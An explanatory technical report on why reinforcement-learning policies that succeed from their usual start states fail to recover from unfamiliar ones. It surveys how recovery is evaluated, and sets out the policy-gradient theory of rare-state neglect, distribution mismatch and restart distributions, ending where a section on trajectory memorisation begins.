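# Why a policy that succeeds from its usual start can fail to recover from unfamiliar states

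## Start states, unfamiliar states and how recovery is tested

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained a simulated walker on a standard benchmark task. The walker walks very well when it starts upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push makes it fall, and it cannot get up.

The walker's controller is a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Policies trained this way, or by copying recorded demonstrations, often succeed almost every time from their usual starting situations but fail from situations slightly off their usual path, even though the task is still possible from there. The same thing happens to robot arms after a fumbled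 grasp and to language-model agents that operate a computer after a wrong click. Researchers have several mostly compatible explanations, but comparing them requires some vocabulary and a fair way of testing.

### The basic terms

At each step of a reinforcement-learning task, the world is in some *state*. For the walker, this is roughly the positions and speeds of its joints. The policy picks an *action*, here a set of torques. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities are called the *dynamics*. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number defined by the task's designer, such as the walker's forward speed. One run from a first state to the end is an *episode*.

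The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: a reward that arrives t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the average return that π collects from there. In the notation of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*,

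$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,\ s_0=s\Big].$$

Q^π(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The action's *advantage*, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much higher this return is than the policy's average return from the same state.

Every episode has to begin somewhere, and the *start distribution*, written ρ, gives the probability of each first state. In the walker's benchmark ρ is very narrow. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest value averaged over ρ. Where that policy then spends its time is its *visitation distribution*, written d:

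$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid \pi,\ s_0\sim\rho).$$

The sum combines the probabilities that the policy is in state s at each step, discounted as before, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares of all states add up to one. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a policy falls in one run out of a thousand, always at step 100, and never gets up. The states on the ground then have a total share of 0.001 × 0.99^100, or about 0.0004. They are *unfamiliar states* for this policy, meaning states it rarely or never visits when it runs from its start distribution.

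### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divided the states of a task into three sets. *On-policy* states are those that the trained policy has more than some tiny probability of encountering when it runs from the usual start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy could reach from the same start but this one does not. *Unreachable* states are valid states that no policy reaches from that start.

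Their small example is a grid on which the agent starts from a fixed square and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally, so it can never reach the upper left corner. An agent placed in that corner could still travel to the goal, which makes the corner a sensible place to test it. A fallen walker, by contrast, is in an off-policy state, one that many clumsy policies would reach.

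A policy is capable of *repetition* if it does well in on-policy states, *interpolation* if it does well in off-policy states, and *extrapolation* if it does well in unreachable states. Witty and colleagues had in mind agents that estimate values as they act, so their definition of doing well has two parts. The agent's estimate must be close to the return it actually gets, and that return must be close to the best possible. Only the second part applies to a policy that makes no such estimates.

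Ordinary testing, from the same start as in training, measures only repetition. Interpolation is stronger evidence of generalisation, but it is not conclusive. With enough exploration, an agent that keeps a table with an entry for every state could fill in all the reachable entries and score perfectly on both repetition and interpolation without generalising at all. An outside evaluator often cannot tell whether this has happened, because "unfamiliar" means only that the finished policy never visits a state, and the agent may have visited that state many times during training.

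### A changed start is different from a changed world

Papers on robustness use "distribution shift" to mean many different things. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five parts of the interaction that can change: the distribution of first states, the way a state produces an observation, the way the policy runs (lower numerical precision, for instance), the dynamics, and the rewards. In the problem of recovery on its own, the last four stay fixed and the agent is in a state it does not usually visit. For example, the floor has the same friction, the camera works, and the goal is the same.

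Under this scheme, unusual states that arise after the reset do not count as a changed start distribution. If a policy's own actions lead it into a rare state, no shift has occurred, although the policy may do just as badly there. A push during an episode is a mixed case because it alters the dynamics while it lasts, then leaves the policy in an unusual state under the original dynamics. To study that state alone, a tester can start an episode in it, which makes the problem purely a change of start distribution.

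Sensors are the easiest of the five to confuse with states. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tests language-model agents by replacing their observations with information from an earlier state or blanking them, while leaving the environment unchanged. One of the test's "recovery" operations is a refresh, which queries the environment again. This corrects a stale observation but would not help a walker on its back get up.

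Training against one kind of change gives uneven protection against another. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested agents trained to withstand disturbed observations by making them take over in the middle of other agents' runs. These agents failed less often than agents trained with the same basic algorithm but without that training on two simulated robots, but not on a third. On all three, they still failed far too often to count as robust.

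### Why a fair test uses recoverable states

The walker may be so far into a fall that no torque will save it, and failing from such a state doesn't show a flaw in the policy. Lan and colleagues therefore test only states they call *controllable*, which this report calls *recoverable*. A state s is recoverable if some run passes through it, earns a high return, and continues for at least L steps after s. The return covers the whole run, so without the last condition, a run that did well for a long time and then collapsed would make the state just before the collapse count as recoverable.

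Under this definition, one successful run by any policy proves that a state is recoverable. Proving that a state is unrecoverable is very hard, because one would have to rule out every possible policy. In practice, testers keep only the states from which a person or program has succeeded, so they tend to leave out the hardest recoverable states.

Recovery tests differ in how much proof they require that a state is recoverable. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,178 failure states from LIBERO, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its definition likewise requires that the goal is not yet met and that some recovery policy would meet it. Human operators demonstrated recoveries in 413 scenarios, but Liu and colleagues used those for training and kept them out of the test set. The evidence for the test states is less direct, since a vision-language model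 reviewed the videos and sorted the failures by difficulty. All six policies compared scored zero on the hardest class of failure in the largest group of tasks. The policies may well be incompetent there, but without a recorded success from those same states, we can't rule out that recovery was impossible from a few of them.

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have four reference policies each make five attempts from every candidate state, and they keep the state only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeed. Every state they keep has therefore been shown to be recoverable. However, the cut-offs partly determine the scores, especially because the four reference policies are among the six that the benchmark compares. The results can be used to rank policies, but they give little indication of how often a robot in ordinary use would recover.

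### Where the test states come from

**Random actions.** The easiest method is to let the policy run normally for a while, force it to take k random actions, and then return control to it. Witty and colleagues did this in a version of the Atari game *Amidar*, using 10 and 20 random actions after 100 to 900 normal steps. The method needs no second agent and works in large environments. However, it mostly tests states near the policy's own path, and the tester has to check that the new states differ from familiar ones and that the random actions haven't ended the episode. It also doesn't prove that recovery from the resulting state is possible.

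The original Atari games are deterministic. The same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences and replays the best one so far. They then introduced *sticky actions*, under which the game ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 at each step and repeats the previous action. The Brute's average score in *Asterix* fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of a standard deep Q-network, which chooses its actions from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

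Varying only the first state, for example by making the agent wait a random number of steps, leaves the agent in full control of its actions. But everything after the start is still deterministic, and an agent can exploit that. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, reveal when a policy ignores its surroundings. However, a policy that responds well to small disturbances can pass this test and still be unable to recover from states far from the ones it usually visits.

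**States from human play.** People reach states that a trained agent has no reason to visit. For their *Amidar* test, Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games each, picked 75 long action sequences, and took nine states from each sequence. The states are varied and certainly reachable, but collecting them takes labour, and they reflect what the players wanted, which may have been novelty or fun more than score. A human state counts as recoverable only if someone finishes the task from it, so Li and colleagues had operators steer a simulated arm into trouble and then complete the original task.

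Experimenters can also stage a failure by hand. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), one trial begins with a robot's two arms holding a brush and a tube just after a failed attempt to insert one into the other. The staged starts use the same types of failure as the training examples, but in different configurations. Success in these trials shows that a policy can recover from new variants of a known type of failure, which is a narrower ability than recovering from a new type.

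An agent can be tested from states that other agents reached in their own runs. Witty and colleagues called this an agent swap, and Lan and colleagues developed it into *relay evaluation*. An independently trained "stranger" agent makes 200 runs. The tester keeps the 100 runs with the highest returns, samples five states from each, and starts the agent under test from each of these states. The agent passes if it keeps going for L steps without falling. Lan and colleagues did this with 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots.

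Relay evaluation has a useful built-in control. When the strangers continued from their own states, they failed less than 4 per cent of the time on average, so almost every failure above that rate is due to the agent under test. The tested agents' failure rates were very high. However, the states all come from the middle of successful runs, where the robot is upright and moving well, but in a posture unfamiliar to the agent taking over. A policy that passes can take over from a competent stranger, but it may still be unable to rise from the floor. The strangers must also be different enough, since agents that behave almost alike would give each other familiar states.

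**Direct edits of the simulator.** To test an agent on states that cannot arise in play, a tester has to create them. Witty and colleagues wrote their own simulator of *Amidar*, in which a player scores by tracing the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. They changed one thing at a time, by filling in a few lines in advance, adding a line, moving or removing enemies, or moving the player. Because everything else stays the same, a drop in score can be attributed to that change, which the other methods rarely allow. In one of their examples, a single extra filled line, which a human player would hardly notice, cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude.

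An edited version of the environment has no existing successful run to compare against, so Witty and colleagues trained a fresh agent on each version as a benchmark. In four of the five versions, the fresh agent reached between 74 and 94 per cent of the original agent's reward. With enemies removed, it reached only 14 per cent, so a poor score by the original agent in that version is hard to interpret. Editing also requires a simulator that allows it, and the tester has to choose changes that could matter in practice.

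**Replay of recorded actions.** The last method rebuilds a state by repeating the actions that led to it. Li and colleagues reset the task, replay the recorded actions up to the point where things had gone wrong, and then let the policy being tested continue with a new allowance of steps. Every policy faces the same state, produced by real interaction and including any objects the gripper knocked over. The method depends on accurate replay, so Li and colleagues accept a state only if the gripper and the objects end up within 2 millimetres of their original positions and the camera images match almost perfectly.

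Two biases remain. The new policy starts without a memory of the events that led to the state, which a robot in use would have. If the recorded run was a policy's own failure, the tester has also picked the state because that policy failed there. On RoboTwin, the second set of simulated tasks in the benchmark, policies recovered from 15 to 20 per cent of states taken from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58 to 70 per cent of the same states. This selection must account for part of the difference.

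Replay is harder on a computer desktop because much of the state is invisible. For example, a configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays each successful run several times and discards any that does not succeed every time, which also removes the more erratic software from the test. In this paper, recovery means that the agent must return the computer to an earlier state, and the test checks whether the rest of the original actions then finish the job. Completing the task by a new route from the damaged state, which is what recovery means for the walker, would not count.

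### One policy can be best from every start

In principle, a policy can be as good as possible at walking without being any worse at getting up. A theorem that Agarwal and colleagues trace to Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959 shows that a single policy exists which achieves the highest possible value from every state. This holds because the dynamics depend only on the current state and action. How the walker came to be on the ground makes no difference to what will get it up again, so a policy can assign the best action to each state.

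The theorem requires the policy to have access to the full state, because if two states look alike but call for different actions, no rule based on appearances can be right in both. The policy class must also be rich enough to contain a policy that is optimal from every state. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) consider training from a *restart distribution* μ, which the trainer chooses in place of the usual start distribution ρ. A policy that is optimal from every state is best under both. Within a restricted class, they warn, the policy that scores highest under μ may do badly under ρ, so a small network can face a trade-off between the two.

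The theorem also guarantees only that such a policy exists. Many other policies get the same score from ρ but do something useless in states they never reach from there. With unlimited practice in every state and a large enough network, the gap between walking and getting up would not have to exist. Real training has limited practice and a limited network, and explanations of the gap differ over which of these limits, or which common training method, contributes most to it.

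## First explanation: recovery is too rarely practised

A policy trained by trial and error improves only at what it tries. A walker that rarely falls gets little practice at getting up, so it never learns how. This explanation holds that only practice is missing. The network may be large enough for both walking and getting up, and the reward may be well chosen. The argument comes from the mathematics of policy gradients, a widely used family of training methods, and its main steps date from 2002.

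### How training weights each state

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the numbers that define a policy, its parameters θ, in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that raises the average return fastest, which is the gradient. The simplest policy of this kind is a table with one parameter θ_{s,a} for each action in each state, where a higher number makes the action more likely. For such a table, Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient as

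$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)}{\partial \theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d^{\pi_\theta}_{\rho}(s)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a),$$

where V(ρ) is the policy's value averaged over the start distribution. The last factor is the action's advantage, the middle one is the probability that the policy already picks the action, and d is the share of time that the policy spends in the state. These factors multiply, so if any of them is close to zero, the parameter hardly moves. An action that would help a fallen walker may have a large advantage. But the policy is rarely on the ground, and when it is, it rarely picks that action.

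The policy in the earlier example falls in one run out of a thousand and stays down. The states on the ground have a combined share of about 0.0004. If one upright posture has a share of 0.04, and the advantages and action probabilities are equal, training adjusts the policy about 100 times as fast in that posture as in a state on the ground, even if that one state accounts for the whole 0.0004.

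According to Agarwal and colleagues, a state's visitation share effectively scales down the learning rate for that state's parameters. They proved that gradient ascent on such a table eventually finds the best policy from every state, provided that episodes have some chance of starting in each state. A walker that always starts upright doesn't meet this condition, and they left open whether the result holds without it.

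In a neural network, all states share the same parameters, so each update sums contributions from many states, still weighted by their visitation shares. If the upright states and the states on the ground require different changes to the parameters, the update will almost always favour the upright states.

The gradient is correct here. If a walker falls in one run out of a thousand, learning to get up perfectly can add only about a thousandth of a run's worth of reward to its average. Kakade and Langford conclude that the usual objective "is insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They worried mainly about unlikely states that lie on the way to a much better return, where neglect eventually hurts the usual score too. But a good walker doesn't need to fall, so neglecting recovery barely affects its usual score.

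### Two small problems in which practice runs out

Kakade and Langford illustrate the difficulty with a chain of n states that has a goal at its right end. In each state, two actions move the agent left and one moves it right, so an untrained policy that picks all three equally often tends to drift away from the goal. Starting from the left end, it needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal.

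The formula comes from adding up how long each advance takes. Moving right from the leftmost state takes 3 steps on average, since one action in three moves the agent right. From any later state, a move left forces the agent to repeat the previous advance, so the average is 3 plus twice the average for the previous state. The advances therefore take 3, 9, 21, 45 steps and so on. A chain of ten states takes about 3,000 steps, one of twenty about 3 million, and one of fifty on the order of 10^15. At a million steps a second, the fifty-state chain would take about a century. Until the agent first reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, so the policy can't start to improve.

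Getting up from the floor loosely resembles this structure. A robot has to roll over, draw in its legs, shift its weight and push, and a wrong torque at any stage can put it back on the floor. A policy may therefore not learn to stand up from being on the ground only a few times.

The other example has only two states, i and j, so neither is hard to reach because of distance. The initial policy spends 80 per cent of its time in i and 20 per cent in j. Training makes the agent more likely to stay in i, so it visits j less and learns more slowly there. The share of time in j falls from 0.2 to as low as 10^-7, and the average reward stays almost flat at 1 for a long period, which Kakade and Langford plot on a scale of ten million time units. They computed this curve for an infinitesimally small learning rate, so neither noisy samples nor overly large steps cause the plateau. An agent that had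 to learn from samples would do even worse, because it could get information about j only by visiting it.

This example resembles the walker's situation more than the chain does. The policy gets less and less practice in j because it is getting better at something else, just as each improvement in walking leaves the walker with fewer falls from which to learn to get up.

### Why a better estimate does not help

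A trainer who tries to estimate a small gradient more precisely can get its size nearly right and still not learn which way to change the policy. Suppose the true gradient has a length of one millionth. An estimate of exactly zero is wrong by only a millionth, but it gives no direction for gradient ascent to follow. Kakade and Langford point out that earlier analysis suggested a fairly small sample is enough to estimate the gradient's magnitude to within a fixed tolerance. That accuracy is not enough when the whole gradient is smaller than the tolerance, which can happen while the policy is still far from its best.

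Taking larger steps doesn't solve the problem either. Every estimate contains noise from the states the policy visits often, and a larger step magnifies that noise as much as it does the small contribution from the ground.

Another idea is to let a different policy, the guide, collect the experience. A guide that mostly moves right would soon reach the end of the chain. The trainer could then use *importance weights*, which multiply each run by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the guide. In the fifty-state chain, the shortest successful run consists of 49 moves to the right. An untrained policy produces it with probability (1/3)^49, or about 4 × 10^-24, so the guide's successes receive almost no weight. Since the weights average one, some runs that the guide almost never produces must have exponentially large weights. An estimate from any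 sample of practical size will therefore be either close to zero or dominated by a few very rare runs.

Even perfect importance weights would only recover the gradient that the current policy would have produced from its own experience. That gradient would be just as tiny, with the same low weight on rare states. To give those states more influence, the trainer has to change the objective.

### An illustrative walker

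The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose a walker falls once in 1,000 episodes and gets up by chance after one fall in 200. It then recovers once in every 200,000 episodes. If training improves its walking until it falls only once in 10,000 episodes, it recovers only once in every 2,000,000. If the trainer instead starts a tenth of all episodes with the walker on the ground, it recovers once in every 2,000 episodes, and this rate no longer drops as the walking improves.

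| Situation | Episodes per successful recovery | Successes in a million episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One fall in 1,000 episodes | 200,000 | 5 |
| One fall in 10,000 episodes | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| A tenth of episodes start on the ground | 2,000 | 500 |

Changing the starts gives the policy 100 times as much practice as in the first row and 1,000 times as much as in the second, while leaving nine-tenths of the episodes for ordinary walking. In the table, the chance of getting up stays fixed at one in 200, but in real training each success should raise it a little. So 500 successes might lead to steady improvement, whereas the effect of five might be lost among the updates for walking.

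The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Early in training, the walker falls in almost every episode. At the same odds, it would get up about once in every 200 episodes, ten times as often as in the last row. If practice is all that matters, it should learn to get up before it learns to walk. Several things could explain why it doesn't. An untrained policy's chance of getting up may be far below one in 200, or every episode may end at the fall, which leaves no practice. The policy may also learn something about getting up but lose it later, once the falls stop and the updates for walking keep changing the shared parameters. In that last case, the cause is still a lack of practice, but only late in training, so the total amount of practice over the whole of training would not show it.

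### The distribution mismatch coefficient

The argument so far shows that training neglects rare states. To say how much this can cost, one needs to relate the gradient to the distance from the best policy. Kakade and Langford proved an identity, now called the *performance difference lemma*, that does part of this. For an optimal policy π* and any policy π,

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

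The shortfall of π therefore depends on the advantages available in the states that the optimal policy visits, whereas the gradient depends on those in the states that π itself visits. If π hardly ever visits a state in which it could do much better, the gradient can be almost zero while the shortfall stays large.

Agarwal and colleagues connect the two in what they call a gradient-domination lemma. It applies to a policy whose parameters are simply the action probabilities in each state. Training episodes start from a distribution μ, which may or may not be the usual ρ. Then

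$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}}{d^{\pi}_{\mu}}\right\|_{\infty}G\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}}{\mu}\right\|_{\infty}G,\qquad G=\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\mu).$$

G is the largest gain predicted from the gradient for a switch from π to any other policy π̄. When training has stalled, G is close to zero. For each state, the first fraction divides how often the optimal policy visits it when starting from ρ by how often the current policy visits it when starting from μ. The double bars with the infinity sign mean that only the largest of these ratios counts, so the bound can be very loose if the current policy visits even one state far less often than the optimal policy does.

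The second fraction replaces the current policy's visits with μ. A policy spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in the first state of the episode, so d(s) is never less than (1 − γ)μ(s). The replacement therefore introduces a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The ratio of the optimal policy's visits to μ is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. It doesn't depend on the current policy, so a trainer can influence it by choosing μ.

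The proof begins with the performance difference lemma and replaces the optimal policy's action in each state with the action of highest advantage, which cannot lower the total. It then multiplies and divides each state's term by how often the current policy visits that state. Taking the largest resulting ratio outside the sum leaves G.

The lemma holds for any pair of distributions, so it also applies to recovery. Here μ is the usual upright start, and σ, a test distribution in which the walker starts on the ground, takes the place of ρ. Suppose a good policy takes 50 steps to get up. With γ at 0.99, it spends 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.4, of its discounted time on the ground. The trained policy from the earlier example spends 0.0004 of its time there. The first ratio must therefore be at least about 1,000 for some state, so a stalled gradient is very weak evidence of how well the policy recovers.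 The mismatch coefficient is infinite, because no training episode starts on the ground.

Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, explains how the coefficient depends on μ. The coefficient is finite only if μ gives some probability to every state that the optimal policy visits. If μ is uniform, the coefficient is at most the number of states. It equals 1 if training and testing both start from the states the optimal policy occupies in the long run. So if every training episode starts from the typical states of an excellent walker, the coefficient is 1 for tests of walking, but the policy may get no practice at recovering from the ground.

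Agarwal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of updates gradient ascent needs, and it grows with the square of the coefficient. Xiao proved a better bound that depends less strongly on the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but it still grows with the square of the coefficient.

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "mismatch" in another sense, to mean that most programs sample the steps of an episode equally, whereas the gradient formula discounts later steps. This discrepancy shrinks as γ approaches 1 and does not concern unvisited states. The paper's proofs that training still reaches the optimum assume that every state that matters has a positive chance of starting an episode, so they too do not cover a walker that never starts on the ground.

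### A gradient that vanishes even when it is exact

The guarantees above are upper limits on training time, so they don't show that a large coefficient actually slows training. To show that it does, Agarwal and colleagues constructed another chain, with H + 2 states, four actions, and a reward only at the far end. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so the distant reward still matters. They consider any policy that gives every action some probability but chooses the action leading towards the reward less than a quarter of the time in every state.

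When H is large, the gradient of such a policy is at most (1/3)^(H/4) in size, while its value is at least about H/8 below the best possible. For H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10^-119 and the shortfall is at least 125. Standard single-precision arithmetic would round this gradient to zero. Many higher-order derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't solve the problem.

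Even a trainer who computed the gradient exactly, with no sampling error, would conclude that the policy was close to a good solution. The lemma gives no assurance in this chain, because the ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's grows at least in proportion to 4^H.

Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with its length. This supports the practice explanation, because the same task becomes manageable once the agent is made to visit states it would otherwise not reach.

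The argument is weaker for the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour. When the policy is a table and the gradients are exact, this rescaling cancels the visitation share completely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of the best value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the mismatch coefficient. So in principle, a state that the policy visits once in a million episodes can improve as quickly as any other.

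Natural gradients solve the problem of small updates in rare states, but not the lack of data there. To update a rare state at full speed, the method needs the exact advantages of the actions there, and a program that learns from samples can only estimate these by visiting the state. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) makes the same qualification for trust-region methods, close relatives of the natural gradient that limit how far each update can change the policy. These methods avoid the coefficient only when there are no approximation or estimation errors. The paper also proves that, counting only states reachable from the usual start, the coefficient is always finite for a policy that gives every action some probability, but a finite number can still be as large as the 10^15 steps of the earlier chain.

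### Changing where episodes begin

If the problem is that ρ and the current policy together determine what gets practised, a direct remedy is to replace ρ. Kakade and Langford propose training on V(μ), the average value from a restart distribution μ that spreads episodes more evenly over the states. This requires more control over the environment than ordinary training does. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, places this level of control between a single unbroken stretch of experience, where the agent can never go back, and a simulator that the trainer can set to any state. With restarts, the trainer can draw a fresh state from μ but can't choose a particular one.

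Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, works in rounds. In each round, a separate procedure proposes a policy π′ that chooses better actions in most of the states visited from μ. The algorithm then moves only a fraction α of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

Switching fully to π′ could make the policy worse, because π′ may choose badly in some states. With a small enough α, each round is sure to improve the value under μ. The algorithm stops when the procedure can no longer find a worthwhile improvement, and the maximum number of rounds depends neither on μ nor on the number of states. But with a poorly chosen μ the algorithm may stop at a worse policy, because the bound on the final policy's shortfall is proportional to the mismatch coefficient.

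Starting episodes from every state with equal probability is safe but can be very inefficient. A robot with 20 joints, each crudely described as being in one of ten positions, has 10^20 states, and the uniform distribution guarantees only that the coefficient is at most 10^20. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. For recovery, these include the states that a robot following a good policy would pass through as it gets up from the floor, so a trainer might start some episodes with the robot lying down and others with it kneeling.

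Kakade and Langford warn that when the policy class is limited, the best policy under the training start distribution μ may be poor under the usual start distribution ρ. This applies to any choice of μ. For example, a controller might have only one adjustable stiffness setting, when getting up requires stiff joints and walking requires loose ones. If half of the training episodes start on the ground, the best compromise may stand up reliably but walk badly. Kakade and Langford propose training on a mixture of μ and ρ, which at least makes it possible for the score under ρ to improve, but they show that no method can guarantee that both scores improve at every update.

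### Rare events that the agent does not cause

Some failures begin with events that the robot's actions don't make more or less likely. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gives the example of a sudden gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Such events happen with a small fixed probability, and ordinary training includes too few of them to estimate how much harm they do. Frank and colleagues assume a simulator in which the trainer can raise that probability. Their algorithm then corrects for the increase by weighting each transition by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one.

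Frank and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network that links ten cities. Each link fails about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm learned to simulate failures far more often, about once every 54 days per link. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the estimate from a standard method fluctuated widely and needed much longer runs to reach the same figure. In a smaller test with random problems, they gave the standard method 2,300 steps for every step their own method took, enough for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the rare event, and it still did worse.

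Importance weights work here, although they failed in the chain. The correction for a link failure is a single ratio of about 1 to 27, whereas the correction for a run along the chain multiplies 49 ratios together. The task is also easier, because Frank and colleagues only estimate the value of a fixed policy. Their results show that rarity alone can ruin an estimate and that extra exposure can repair it, but not that a policy given this exposure will learn to recover.

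The corrected estimate counts a failure at its true frequency, so a policy trained on it would still gain little from learning to recover from an event that almost never happens. Training from a restart distribution without this correction gives recovery more weight than its frequency in normal use would justify, which a trainer who cares about safety may want.

### When good coverage is not enough

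More recent theory shows limits to what practice in the right states can achieve. The classic guarantees for learning with restarts need a condition on the policy class called *policy completeness*. For every policy in the class, the class must also contain a policy that picks the best action for the present step in every state, given that the first policy will control all later steps. This is much stronger than requiring the class to contain an optimal policy.

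Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, show that conservative policy iteration and a related algorithm can fail without this condition, even when μ covers the states well. If the class need not contain an optimal policy, then for any algorithm, the number of episodes needed to find the best policy in the class can grow exponentially with episode length. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same result and gives an intuition for it. In the problem used for the proof, μ also puts weight on states that no policy can reach from the usual start. An agent that restarts from μ and plays any fixed sequence of actions therefore receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the rewards give no information about which sequence is good.

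That left open whether an optimal policy in the class would be enough. Li (2026) proves in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* that it isn't. In Li's construction, μ has excellent coverage, since no policy visits any state more than four times as often as μ does, but the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The problem is like a combination lock, because the rewards after a restart are informative only if the agent gets every remaining action right. Observations almost never repeat, so the agent can't learn how the lock works by recognising where it is.

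Li shows that the exponent grows only with the square root of the episode's length under a stricter coverage condition, which limits how strongly any single action can concentrate the next state relative to μ. The algorithm learns the last block of steps first and then works backwards. The exponent increases with the length of the blocks, because the algorithm has to guess whole sequences of actions within each one, and with the number of blocks, because errors multiply from one block to the next. The best balance is a block length equal to the square root of the episode's length.

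A fallen walker faces an easier problem than these worst cases, because it can get partial credit for raising its body and sprawled postures look much alike. But the results show that starting often enough in the right places does not guarantee that a policy will learn to recover. Learning also depends on the feedback the policy gets and which policies can be represented. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that when a few hidden states generate many different observations, as in the lock, learning becomes feasible if the trainer can both draw states from a μ that meets the stricter condition and return to any state already seen. Returning lets the trainer try different actions from exactly the same position, which makes up for much of what ordinary restarts lack.

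### What the explanation predicts, and the case against it

If lack of practice is the main cause, then of two policies with the same network and training method, the one with more useful experience in a state should recover better from it. Recovery should stagnate, or even get worse, as ordinary performance approaches perfection. Starting more episodes from unfamiliar states should close much of the gap without changing the network or the reward. Researchers have tested this prediction with several kinds of restart. The improvement should be greatest in the states where the extra episodes begin and those the policy passes through afterwards. A policy that had plenty of successful practice in a state late in training and still failed there would count against the explanation.

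The main objection is that a neural network shouldn't need practice in every state, just as people don't need to rehearse every possible fall to get up from a new one. The clearest versions of the argument concern tables, in which each state has its own parameters and nothing learned in one carries over to another. A network uses the same parameters in every state, so much of what it learns about balance while walking might apply to a stumble, and some of it might even help after it has fallen.

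Agarwal and colleagues' theory allows for this possibility. For policies that share features across states, they analyse a method that fits a simple formula to the values of actions in the states visited during training. The *transfer error* is the error of the best such fit in the states that a good policy would visit. If it is small, the guarantee depends on whether the training states vary along the same features as those states, rather than on the mismatch coefficient. This can be true even if the two sets of states hardly overlap. A walker might then learn about being on the ground from a modest range of other postures. Agarwal and colleagues remark that modern machine learning often transfers much better than worst-case theory would suggest.

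If the fit transfers badly, the mismatch coefficient matters again, because the transfer error can be as large as the ordinary fitting error multiplied by that coefficient and by 1/(1 − γ). Sharing parameters can also do harm, because an update that improves walking may change the policy's behaviour on the ground, and without practice there, nothing corrects the damage. The policy-gradient argument shows that ordinary training puts almost no direct pressure on a policy to recover, but it doesn't establish how much recovery a network learns from practice elsewhere.

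## Second explanation: the policy has memorised its own trajectories

The second explanation is that trained policies often learn only which actions work along their own usual path. This knowledge is of little use a short distance from that path. A walker that had instead learned how its torques affect its balance could use that knowledge in postures it had never been in.

The best evidence for this view comes from failures in states that closely resemble ones the policy handles well. Getting up from the ground takes different movements from walking, so lack of practice easily explains why a walker can't do it. Lack of practice is a weaker explanation when a game-playing agent stops moving because one line on the board is already filled in, since the agent has traced such lines over tens of millions of moves.

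### Why training allows a narrow rule

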